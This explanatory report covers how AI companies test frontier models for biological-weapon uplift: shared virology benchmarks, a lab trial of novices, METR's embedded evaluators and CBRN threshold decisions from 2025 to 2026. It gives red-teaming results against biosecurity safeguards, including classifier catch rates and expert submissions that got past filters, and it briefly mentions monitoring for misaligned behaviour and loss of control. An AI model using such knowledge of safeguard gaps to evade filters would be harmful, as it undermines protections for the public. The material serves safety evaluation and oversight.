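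Meta, Reflection and xAI name the virology test in their own documents. The list in *2025 in Review* covers all of SecureBio's tests, including private ones, so it doesn't show that all five companies use the virology test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* says the test's questions are available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers.

### The bacterial threat benchmark

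The fund's other test set, from Nemesys Insights, contains 1,010 prompts about bacterial threats. Ackerman and colleagues designed it partly in response to weaknesses in earlier tests. For example, a model that answers only a quarter of a test's questions correctly might look safe, even if those answers together give nearly complete instructions for one dangerous task. Grouping prompts by task makes this easier to detect.

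They also wanted prompts that web searches cannot answer, so that the choice of questions already takes uplift into account. The virology test instead measures a model's accuracy, and the company has to judge afterwards how much of the model's knowledge a person could have found without it.

In the third paper in the same series, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tried the prompts on one openly available model. The test has no answer key, so 15 specialists in biology, biodefence and covert operations graded the 942 answers that remained after the team removed refusals, duplicates and nonsense. The specialists rated each answer for accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger to the public, and estimated how likely a user would be to accept it. The team didn't name the model because attackers could be drawn to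 one that answers these prompts.

This method can find partial or unexpected help that a multiple-choice test would miss. But each specialist had to read 200 to 400 answers, which is slow when companies release new models every few weeks. Specialists hired by different companies could also grade the same answers differently. The virology test avoids that problem because its questions have fixed answers.

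The published trial covers one model, and Nemesys names no company that uses the set. The first paper mentions earlier experiments that Nemesys can't describe or attribute because of non-disclosure and security concerns, so Nemesys may have undisclosed clients. The bacterial set is evidence that the Forum's founders wanted common tests, but so far there is no comparable evidence that they adopted this one.

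### Whether current models have outgrown the tests

Models now outscore experts on the virology test, although they have not reached full marks. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the virology test's text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period, to about twice the experts' average. Anthropic reported that Claude went from scoring below the experts on virology troubleshooting to scoring comfortably above them within a year. By 2026 a leading model scored about 52% on the full test, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

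The test can still rank models, since there is room between 52% and 100%, but it is much less useful for deciding when to add safeguards. When models scored below the experts, the natural point to act was when a model overtook them. Every leading model is now likely to outscore the experts, so doing so no longer distinguishes a new model from the last one.

Tests in other areas of biology have the same problem as those in virology. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that all publicly described biology tests had quickly become too easy for models, including tests designed to capture practical laboratory skills. Its data ended with Claude Opus 4, and models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models score about as high as possible on the long-form questions it built with Gryphon.

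A model that scores very high on these tests is not necessarily dangerous. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds that models help a great deal with ideas, but that their measured help over the whole course of an attack is low and doesn't rise steadily from one model to the next. So although easy written tests can no longer show that a model is safe, a high score on them doesn't establish that a beginner could carry out an attack.

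SecureBio has responded with harder tests. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests models as agents, which can use software and search tools, and ties its tasks to successive steps towards harm. It also calls for precisely specified human scores for comparison, so that testers can tell what a new model adds. Anthropic now relies more on human judgement for its higher threshold, which concerns help to expert teams. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the company's verdict on that model depended mostly on specialists probing it for weaknesses. If other companies do the same, their methods may diverge as models improve, because human judgement is harder to share than a set of questions.

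### The same test without the same pass mark

A common test makes models easier to compare. When Justen ran every model ten times on each of eight tests, anyone could compare the models' progress. If five companies had each used a private test, outsiders could not have told whether one company's "moderate" result was worse than another's "high". Shared tests also let a small developer such as Reflection check for biological risk without hiring dozens of virologists to write questions.

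Comparing scores on a shared test depends on how well companies report their testing. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that companies were especially weak at providing examples of test material and detailed lists of test conditions. Those conditions matter because a model may do much better with more attempts, more time or access to tools. The questions can also differ. Reflection's report lists 279 questions for the virology test, compared with 322 in the original, so Reflection's score may not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

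Companies may make different decisions even when their models get the same score, because none of the Forum members' thresholds specifies a score on the virology test at which the company must act. If a model scores 45%, one company might treat it as giving novices significant help because it beats most experts. Another might decide that the model adds too little to what a rival's public model, which scores 44%, already offers. Both would have used the test properly but chosen different baselines, and the test's makers can't make that choice for them.

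Companies that share a test also share its mistakes. Suppose five companies each have a dangerous model, and any one test has a 10% chance of missing the danger. If the companies use five unrelated tests, the chance of missing all five models is 1 in 100,000. If they all use one test whose flaw affects every model in the same way, the chance is 1 in 10. The average number of dangerous models missed is 0.5 in both cases, but with the shared test the mistakes happen together, so no company gets a different result that could warn the others.

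The real risk lies between those figures, since companies add tests of their own. But the virology test has known gaps that would affect everyone who relied on it. For example, it would not measure how much a model helped a beginner whose main obstacle was a technique from general molecular biology. Many test designers also replace the most dangerous pathogens with safer ones to avoid spreading hazardous information. Ackerman and colleagues warn that models may have learned different things about the two groups, so results for the safer pathogens may not carry over to the dangerous ones.

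SecureBio's many roles increase this risk. Besides testing models, it has given developers lists of dangerous topics to remove from training data, and *2025 in Review* reports that several leading models' designs drew on them. If SecureBio left a topic off its lists, it might well leave the same topic out of its tests, and a model could then look safe only because neither covered that topic. Governments might also miss the error, because SecureBio has a research contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and takes part in another contract to provide biological tests to the EU's AI Office.

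SecureBio also earns money from the companies that license its tests and has received grants from the Forum. That gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, though a multi-year philanthropic grant and its government work make it less dependent on them. Its leaders acknowledge the largest uncertainty, which is how scores on its tests relate to real-world risk.

### METR staff inside Anthropic and OpenAI

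In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving METR much deeper access. METR mainly studies whether AI systems might escape human control, and it accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had already assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but only for the risk that the agents would act against their developers' wishes.

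On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had employee-like access to the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for METR and three other groups, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

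The published scope of METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI does not mention biology. METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how much AI speeds up the company's own research. At OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and assess the systems that monitor models, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Anthropic lists SecureBio as a separate evaluator, but its announcement describes employee-like access only for METR. The consultancy Accenture will also embed evaluators at Anthropic to test models and safeguards, under a partnership in which each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

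These arrangements therefore can't explain how the companies came to agree on a biological threshold. They could affect how companies apply it, if either company extended them to biology. An evaluator who saw the full test results and internal discussions at both companies could check whether they treated similar models alike, which outsiders can't do from published reports. The evaluator could also pass one company's methods to the other without either publishing them.

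How much the public would learn is less certain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its October assessment, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and describe which evidence it had to leave out. That was an improvement on its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, when METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

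OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the terms of the company's new pilot are much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Without common standards, METR could assess both OpenAI and Anthropic and still be unable to publish a comparison, because each company decides separately what METR must leave out.

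## The laboratory trial of novices funded through the Forum

In the summer of 2025 the research non-profit Active Site tested whether AI models help novices in a real laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, funded the trial. Novices who had AI models were no more likely to finish the main sequence of tasks than novices who had only the internet, though they got somewhat further through the individual steps. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large benefit from the models. Companies could not have used even a precise result to determine whether their models had crossed the threshold, because none of the thresholds specifies how much help counts as significant.

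### How the trial worked

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people recruited around Boston who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About four in five were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

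Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks modeled a viral reverse genetics workflow, the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate. They gave participants safety training and a short course on using AI models, but no technical instruction.

The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant succeeded at all three core tasks. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial, but before learning who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen it to favour either group.

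The participants fit Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions of a novice fairly well, since most had some scientific education. The internet group had no chatbots, so the comparison is close to Google's baseline but not to Amazon's, which would normally include rivals' chatbots. Participants with chatbots could switch freely between the three companies' models. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the leading models, and no company could use it to calculate a figure for its own model.

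The trial also covered only part of what the thresholds describe. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or deploy anything, so the trial could not measure whether a model helps with those stages.

### Why the main result is so uncertain

The last column of the table gives the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when this probability is below 5%.

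| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models | Probability if models made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 76% |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 5.9% |
| Succeeded at cell culture, among regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 2.5% |

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so one or two participants could have changed the main result. If two more people in the model group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's. Hong and colleagues calculated that the model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models making novices much less successful, having no effect, or raising their success rate from about 7% to 17%.

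The researchers had expected far more people to finish. They chose the size of the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant about 12% of the model group finishing.

Outside forecasters also overestimated how well the novices would do. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. Virologists gave the least accurate forecasts, at 30% and 40%, while people with a record of accurate forecasting predicted 8% and 16%. The experts overestimated both what novices could do alone and what the models would add.

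Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an unregistered analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was about an 86% chance that the models helped at all. The interval's upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence. The pooled analysis uses much more of the data, but it deserves less weight than a registered outcome because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

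The model group also got further through the tasks. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. The step results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who gets through the early steps of a task is counted again at the later ones. They do suggest that models helped people get started, and some participants might have finished given more than eight weeks.

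Participants did not find the models especially useful. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the group given models thought less of them as the trial went on. Two in five people in that group never uploaded an image to a model. Those who used the models most did no better at cell culture, although more practice might have helped.

### Whether the uplift was "significant"

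A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce. In the companies' thresholds, "significant" means large enough to require stronger safeguards. Statistical significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect, so a small trial can miss an effect that large. The lack of a statistically significant difference in the main outcome therefore doesn't show that the models were below the threshold.

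The pooled estimate does not settle the question either. A company that required novices' success to double would consider 1.4-fold too little, although the interval includes a doubling, while one that acted on any probable increase would add safeguards. A 1.4-fold uplift on the internet group's 6.6% success rate would mean about three more successes for every 100 novices. How much that matters depends on how many people would try and how much harm each could do, and the word "significant" doesn't specify either.

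Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful novice uplift. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced that the trial aimed to find out whether AI can "meaningfully uplift" novices, but did not specify what result would qualify. The best time for the members to agree on a figure was before anyone knew the outcome, when no company could have chosen one to suit its own models.

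Others have suggested numbers that could serve as a starting point. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), gave 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. An increase of that size would more than triple a success rate of 6.6%.

Parry and colleagues tried to connect uplift to risk. They asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when forecasters imagined a trial in which 25% of the model group succeeded and 5% of the internet group did. A company could use such estimates to decide how much uplift to accept, but they are an unreliable basis for a rule because the forecasters disagreed widely. The middle half of the original answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold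 range.

Amazon has published a more exact rule for when uplift counts as "material", the word used in its threshold. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Amazon researchers and Nemesys Insights, requires the uplift to be statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons and to equal at least 10% of the scale used to measure it.

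Amazon designed this rule for scoring written plans, but an assessor who applied its two tests to the laboratory trial could reach either verdict, depending on how they analysed the data. The 13.5-point gap in cell culture is large enough but just misses statistical significance. Among regular attenders, the gap is 17.2 points and passes both tests, but it is no longer statistically significant if the assessor corrects for the trial's five main comparisons.

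A rule in percentage points is also much stricter for hard tasks than for easy ones. A 10-point rise would have multiplied the success rate for the core sequence by 2.5 but raised the rate for cell culture by less than a fifth. A rule based on ratios, by contrast, is stricter for easy tasks. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so even a model that made everyone succeed would have shown only a 1.8-fold uplift. Companies that wanted to define "significant" with a number would also have to agree on the task and the measure.

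### What the funders did

The Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation paid for the trial. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it or over how the researchers carried it out. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the trial's advisory board. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists ten board members, including Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director.

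The board also assessed whether publishing the results would be dangerous, and it authorised publication. The Forum therefore had one voice among ten in the decision to publish. It had promised a review by an "independent" board, but the board was not fully independent, because it included both of the funders the Forum named.

A finding of little uplift also suited the companies behind the Forum, since it weakened the case for expensive safeguards. But the result would have been hard for the funders to steer, because the researchers had registered the main outcome, an independent statistician assigned participants to groups, and the analysis code is public. The researchers also reported signs that models helped and warned against treating their figures as a worst case.

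The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. Any of the Forum's members could have paid that alone, so joint funding mattered more because it gave rivals the same evidence. If each company had run its own trial of this size, with so few people finishing, one might have found a threefold uplift and another none, purely by chance. Each could then have used its own data to defend its decision. With a joint trial, companies can still disagree about whether the uplift was significant, but they have the same figures for what novices achieved with and without models.

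The trial also brought the companies' specialists into one project. Hong and colleagues thank named staff at all six Forum members for help with its design and operations. These people would have had to consider who counts as a novice, what the comparison group may use and what counts as success, the points on which their employers' thresholds differ. One of them, Satyapriya Krishna of Amazon, also co-wrote Amazon's study of uplift. The acknowledgements are better evidence of contact between the companies over testing than a shared phrase in their frameworks would be, but they don't show who influenced whom.

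The trial cannot explain the wording of the thresholds, because Hong and colleagues published its results in February 2026, nine months after the Forum reported its consensus. It did not prompt the first safeguards either, since, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic had turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution before the trial began. The Forum's director presumably knew the results before the public did, because the board had to approve their release, but there is no public record of whether member companies did.

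### How other trials compare

Most other uplift trials have measured how well people can plan or answer questions, which is cheaper and faster than laboratory work. Hong and colleagues found only a few earlier studies of hands-on work, and these were short or had ten or fewer participants.

Anthropic has run several planning trials, including the one that Deloitte graded. Its later work includes a virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, summarised in *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about that model. The other large trial of novices, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), used eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten of its participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares it with the laboratory trial, which came out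 in the same month.

| Trial | Participants | What they did | Result with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory tasks over eight weeks | 5.2% completed the core sequence, against 6.6% without; pooled estimate 1.4-fold |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Computer-based biology tasks | About four times as accurate |
| *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* | 527 non-experts, 139 of them in biology | Written plans | No material uplift in biology |
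| Anthropic's virology trial, in *Section 2* | Not stated in the notes | Virology tasks | Average scores from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of the model |

Models seem to help novices much more with tasks on a computer, where the benefit was fourfold, than with tasks in a laboratory, where it was 1.4-fold. But the trials used different people, tasks and measures, so the gap between these figures does not measure how much of the benefit is lost in the laboratory.

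Amazon's result complicates this account, because its participants worked only on paper and still showed no material uplift in biology. Specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level for 19% of the biology plans, well above the 10% threshold Amazon had set for that separate test. A model can evidently explain as well as an expert without making a novice's plan much better. This is a problem for companies that rely on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test.

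In Amazon's study, the same model did cross the company's numerical threshold for radiological threats. Amazon then added protections, repeated the test and found that the model no longer crossed the threshold. Because Amazon had set the threshold beforehand, outsiders can check that the company acted on it as required.

### Whether the result still holds for newer models

The laboratory trial tested the models of mid-2025, and some of their mistakes have since disappeared. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, written for SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for part of one task that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 of the 77 people with models had got this part right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had started the practical work with an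 approach that could succeed. The others often lacked one because a model had given them wrong advice. Twelve of the 29 (41%) completed the task.

If bad advice stopped many people before their practical skill mattered, better models could help novices more than the trial suggests. That would support Jia and colleagues, who argue against relying on attackers' inexperience as a safeguard. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. But the 29 people who avoided the errors may have been more capable than the rest, so others might not have reached 41% even with good advice. It would take a new trial to measure how much novices gain from the better models.

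No trial of this kind with newer models seems to have been published by November 2026, when Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as future research. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review, described the evidence on uplift in laboratory tasks as mixed.

After learning the results, the forecasters expected 7% of the model group to complete the core sequence if Active Site ran the trial again in 2026, and 11% in 2030. With about 75 people in each group again, researchers would probably not detect even the larger of those changes. To detect it, they would need more participants, more time or tasks that more people can finish.

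Speed is another difficulty, because companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR's post notes that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. The post proposes a large trial about every six months, possibly paid for jointly by AI companies, to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each model are still reliable. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another company's model would be cheap. Finding staff is harder, since the first trial took four people more than a year.

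Under this plan, a company would often learn how much its model helps novices only after releasing it. It could then tighten the safeguards on a model that it runs on its own computers, but not on one that people had already downloaded. A developer of downloadable models would therefore need the evidence before release.

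## How companies decided that a model had reached the threshold

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each put stronger biological safeguards on a new model. Each acted as a precaution, before determining whether its model had crossed the threshold. This is the best evidence that the companies converged in how they applied the threshold. But they relied on different evidence, and by November Google had decided that its model had been below the threshold.

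### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and until May 2025 all its models ran under ASL-2. A model that reaches the novice threshold needs ASL-3. When Anthropic announced the move to ASL-3, it explained that its policy also requires this level if the company has "not yet determined" that a model is far enough below the threshold.

The framework does not quantify "significantly help", but the system card for Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 gives cutoffs for individual tests. In a trial where small groups planned how to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic treated an uplift of up to 2.8-fold as acceptable and one of 5-fold or more as a significant additional risk. People without Claude averaged 25% on the graders' scale, compared with 42% for those with Sonnet 4 (a 1.7-fold uplift) and 63% for those with Opus 4 (2.53-fold).

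Opus 4 was therefore inside the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. The trial could show that a model was safely below the threshold, but it could not show that one was above it, because the control group scored 25% and the upper mark was five times that, or 125%.

Other results were mixed. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic counted a score below 50% as safe and one above 80% as a sign that the model had reached the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%, and Sonnet 4 scored 55% and about 64%. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and below the 27 that would have caused concern. The specialists who tested Opus 4 saw substantially more risk in parts of the process, but the model made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

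Anthropic put Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 through the same tests under the same policy, and released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The different verdicts came from differences between the models, but the tests did not prompt the decision on Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had decided after its previous release to apply ASL-3 protections to its next top model whether or not the tests required them, partly to gain practice.

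The main new safeguard was classifiers that scan prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also monitored conversations afterwards, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks that work across many questions, and exempted some vetted customers from the filters. The company used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that a thief would need to run it. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which would slow the theft of such a large file. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

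### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for a user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says OpenAI would "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry, although the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

OpenAI argued that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High and that, although each new model was only slightly better, several small improvements could together cross the threshold without the crossing being visible in any single comparison. This fits the company's choice of a fixed baseline year.

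ChatGPT agent's test results showed little sign of a jump in capability. On virology questions from SecureBio, it did no better than earlier models, and even the much older GPT-4o beat the average human score. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the agent did better than OpenAI's other models but scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. SecureBio's testers put it at about the level of o3, OpenAI's previous leading model, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5.

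OpenAI also asked seven outside experts to spend three to five hours using a version of the model without safeguards. They thought it would be most useful to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. A less experienced user would still need practical skill and judgement, and the model made mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The most direct evidence of uplift therefore concerned people with more training than the novices described in OpenAI's threshold.

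Before launch, OpenAI added safeguards against experts using the model to make or modify known threats, even though its threshold did not require them. Such misuse was a second route to harm in the threat model that OpenAI developed with SecureBio and other specialists.

OpenAI used several layers of safeguards. It trained the model to refuse, and the model answered difficult prompts from specialists safely 88% of the time. A first filter then picked out conversations about biology, and a second model checked whether each answer was dangerous. In a deliberately hard test, the second model caught about 84% of what it should have blocked. OpenAI also banned users who tried to build a threat. Sixteen specialists with relevant PhDs tried to get past an early version of these defences. They made 179 submissions, and 16 of those exceeded the company's limits for biological risk. OpenAI fixed these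 or decided on review that the content was allowed.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, recommends in *Risky Business* that other developers follow OpenAI in classifying a model as High without definitive evidence. OpenAI did so again in August with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 system.

### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025

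Google tests its models against two levels. The critical capability level is the threshold in its framework, and the alert threshold is a lower level meant to warn that a model is getting close. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, reports that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN. The company could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level, and needed more study to decide.

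Google DeepMind's main evidence was the judgement of 15 experts, eight of them from inside the company, who worked through what an attacker with few resources would have to do. The company then asked them how much the model would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the chance of success without the model but thought that the model helped substantially more than web searches with some stages. In interim results, outside testers found that the model's answers were sometimes specific enough to act on, but they also found errors that only an expert would notice.

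Google added filters, two stages of monitoring, limits on use and penalties for abusive accounts. It already had the security against theft that its framework recommended for the critical level. Before the model's release, an internal council reviewed the written case that these measures were enough.

### How alike the three decisions were

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
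|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 |
| Verdict | Could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | Treated as High without "definitive evidence" | Alert threshold reached; could not rule out the critical level |
| Baseline | Tools of 2023 | Tools of 2021 | No generative AI |
| SecureBio's virology questions | Above the experts, as the previous model had been | Above the average person, but no better than earlier models | Above earlier Gemini models |
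| Questions from LAB-Bench, a public test of laboratory knowledge | Human level on three sets out of four | Below the median expert | Above earlier Gemini models |
| Main reason given | Planning trial and virology tasks | Small gains adding up over several models | Experts' judgement |

The companies acted within three months of one another and used overlapping tests. Anthropic wrote that major companies share the virology test "via the Frontier Model Forum". This is direct evidence that the Forum helped spread a common way of measuring biological risk.

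But the shared test was not decisive in any of the three cases. The companies used different versions of it, so their scores are hard to compare. Anthropic used the hardest format, OpenAI used 350 unpublished questions on which people averaged 40%, and Google used an earlier version with a single right answer per question. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed the experts' score, yet Anthropic released it under ASL-2. If beating people on this test had been enough to reach the threshold, Anthropic and OpenAI would both have had to act at least one model earlier.

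The companies' reasoning about attackers was more alike than their use of tests. All three concluded that making a weapon would take many exchanges with a model over a long period, giving a company time to notice and intervene, so each relied on monitoring and account bans as well as on blocking single answers. Anthropic credits this view to consultations with SecureBio, Deloitte and others, including a meeting of experts that the Forum organised. OpenAI also worked with SecureBio on its threat model. Here the Forum and SecureBio probably influenced how companies applied the threshold, though anyone who studied the problem might have reached the same view.

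The companies' precautionary rules had similar effects but different logic. Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards unless the company could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. OpenAI made a judgement about a trend. Google had an early warning level, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) later stated the general rule that if the evidence can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, the company labels the model accordingly and adds safeguards.

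The similar timing may mean only that the companies had built similar models. Leading developers release new models every few months and tend to reach a given ability at about the same time, so they could have reached the same conclusion in the same summer without contact. But capability does not fully explain OpenAI's timing, because SecureBio found ChatGPT agent close to o3 on most tasks, and OpenAI had not rated o3 as High. By then OpenAI had worked on biological safeguards for more than a year, and Anthropic had chosen to protect its next model before testing it. The dates may partly reflect when each company had its safeguards ready. OpenAI also knew by July that a rival had taken the same step, but nothing in its system card suggests that this influenced its decision.

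### Google's change of verdict

In November 2025 Google DeepMind reported that further analysis had "confirmed" that Deep Think did not reach the critical level. It also placed its new flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, below even the alert threshold. In the published tests, Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless scored about the same as earlier Gemini models on SecureBio's virology questions and notably better than Deep Think on a set about laboratory cloning.

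In between, in September, Google DeepMind (2025) had "sharpened" its critical levels to identify the most serious threats. The new CBRN level depends on expected harm, so a model could meet the old definition but not the new one if the attackers it helped would still probably fail.

Google also had new evidence. Experts compared Gemini 3 Pro's answers with what they could find on the web and saw little benefit except saved time. An outside tester found that the model might save time for technically trained users, but that people with less training got little from it and were sometimes worse off. In its decision about the model, Google DeepMind, a Forum member, also considered preliminary results from the laboratory trial of novices that the Forum had helped to fund, about three months before the public saw results from that trial.

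Google published only the conclusion of its further analysis of Deep Think, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from the new definition and how much from the new evidence. OpenAI had treated gpt-5-thinking as past its novice threshold in August, but three months later Google put Gemini 3 Pro well below its own threshold. The most likely explanation for this disagreement is that the companies use different standards, since OpenAI asks what a model can help a novice do and Google asks how much extra harm would follow.

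The disagreement had less effect in practice because Google kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution. Both companies' models therefore had similar safeguards, even though the companies had come to opposite conclusions about whether their models had reached the threshold.

### Other companies and other standards

xAI released Grok 4 in the same summer. In the comparison that Google DeepMind published with Deep Think, Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, against 20.3% for o3 and 34.8% for Deep Think. By that rough measure Grok 4 belonged with the models that OpenAI and Google were worried about.

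xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, approaches the risk through the model's behaviour and safeguards, since xAI's limit applies to the risk left after safeguards. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) separates behaviour from capability more clearly. It covers malicious use in one part and in another assesses what the model is capable of, including in CBRN. This makes xAI's tests easier to compare with its rivals' but does not give it the same threshold.

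Amazon's study found no material uplift in biology, and it can be compared with Anthropic's trial because both graded written plans. Amazon requires a gain that is statistically significant and exceeds 10% of the scale. In Anthropic's trial, Opus 4 raised scores by 38 points and Sonnet 4 by 17, so both would have met the size requirement, though the groups might have been too small for a statistically significant result. Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times the control group's score would have allowed a gain of 45 points. A more lenient standard therefore can't explain why Amazon's model came out below the threshold. The explanation must be the model or the test, which used different participants and a different scale.

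Meta could give an equally capable model a lower risk grade than OpenAI would, because Meta's grades depend on what other available tools already offer. This would depend partly on whether Meta counts rivals' models as available tools when their filters block dangerous answers, since an attacker can't easily use those models. Microsoft's definitions use different labels for skill than OpenAI's but would probably lead to the same grade.

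Companies publish much less about some models than others, which makes it harder to check their conclusion that a model is below the threshold. Fortune reported in spring 2025 that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's for Llama 4 were similarly short, and that safety experts had criticised both. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Companies have little reason to publish their evidence when they have no new safeguards to explain to customers and critics.

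Even the detailed reports leave out material that a reader would need to repeat the judgement. Anthropic withheld some of its pass marks, Google withheld its threat models, and OpenAI published only a summary of an internal report on its safeguards. The companies had security reasons for this, but each judged its own model against a standard it had written, partly on evidence that outsiders can't see.

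### The threshold in late 2026

At OpenAI, the novice threshold no longer separates one leading model from another. OpenAI rated gpt-5-thinking High in August 2025. A year later it gave the same rating to both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, apparently including the default model for free ChatGPT users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the two models OpenAI launched on 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are both rated High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra is rated High for AI self-improvement.

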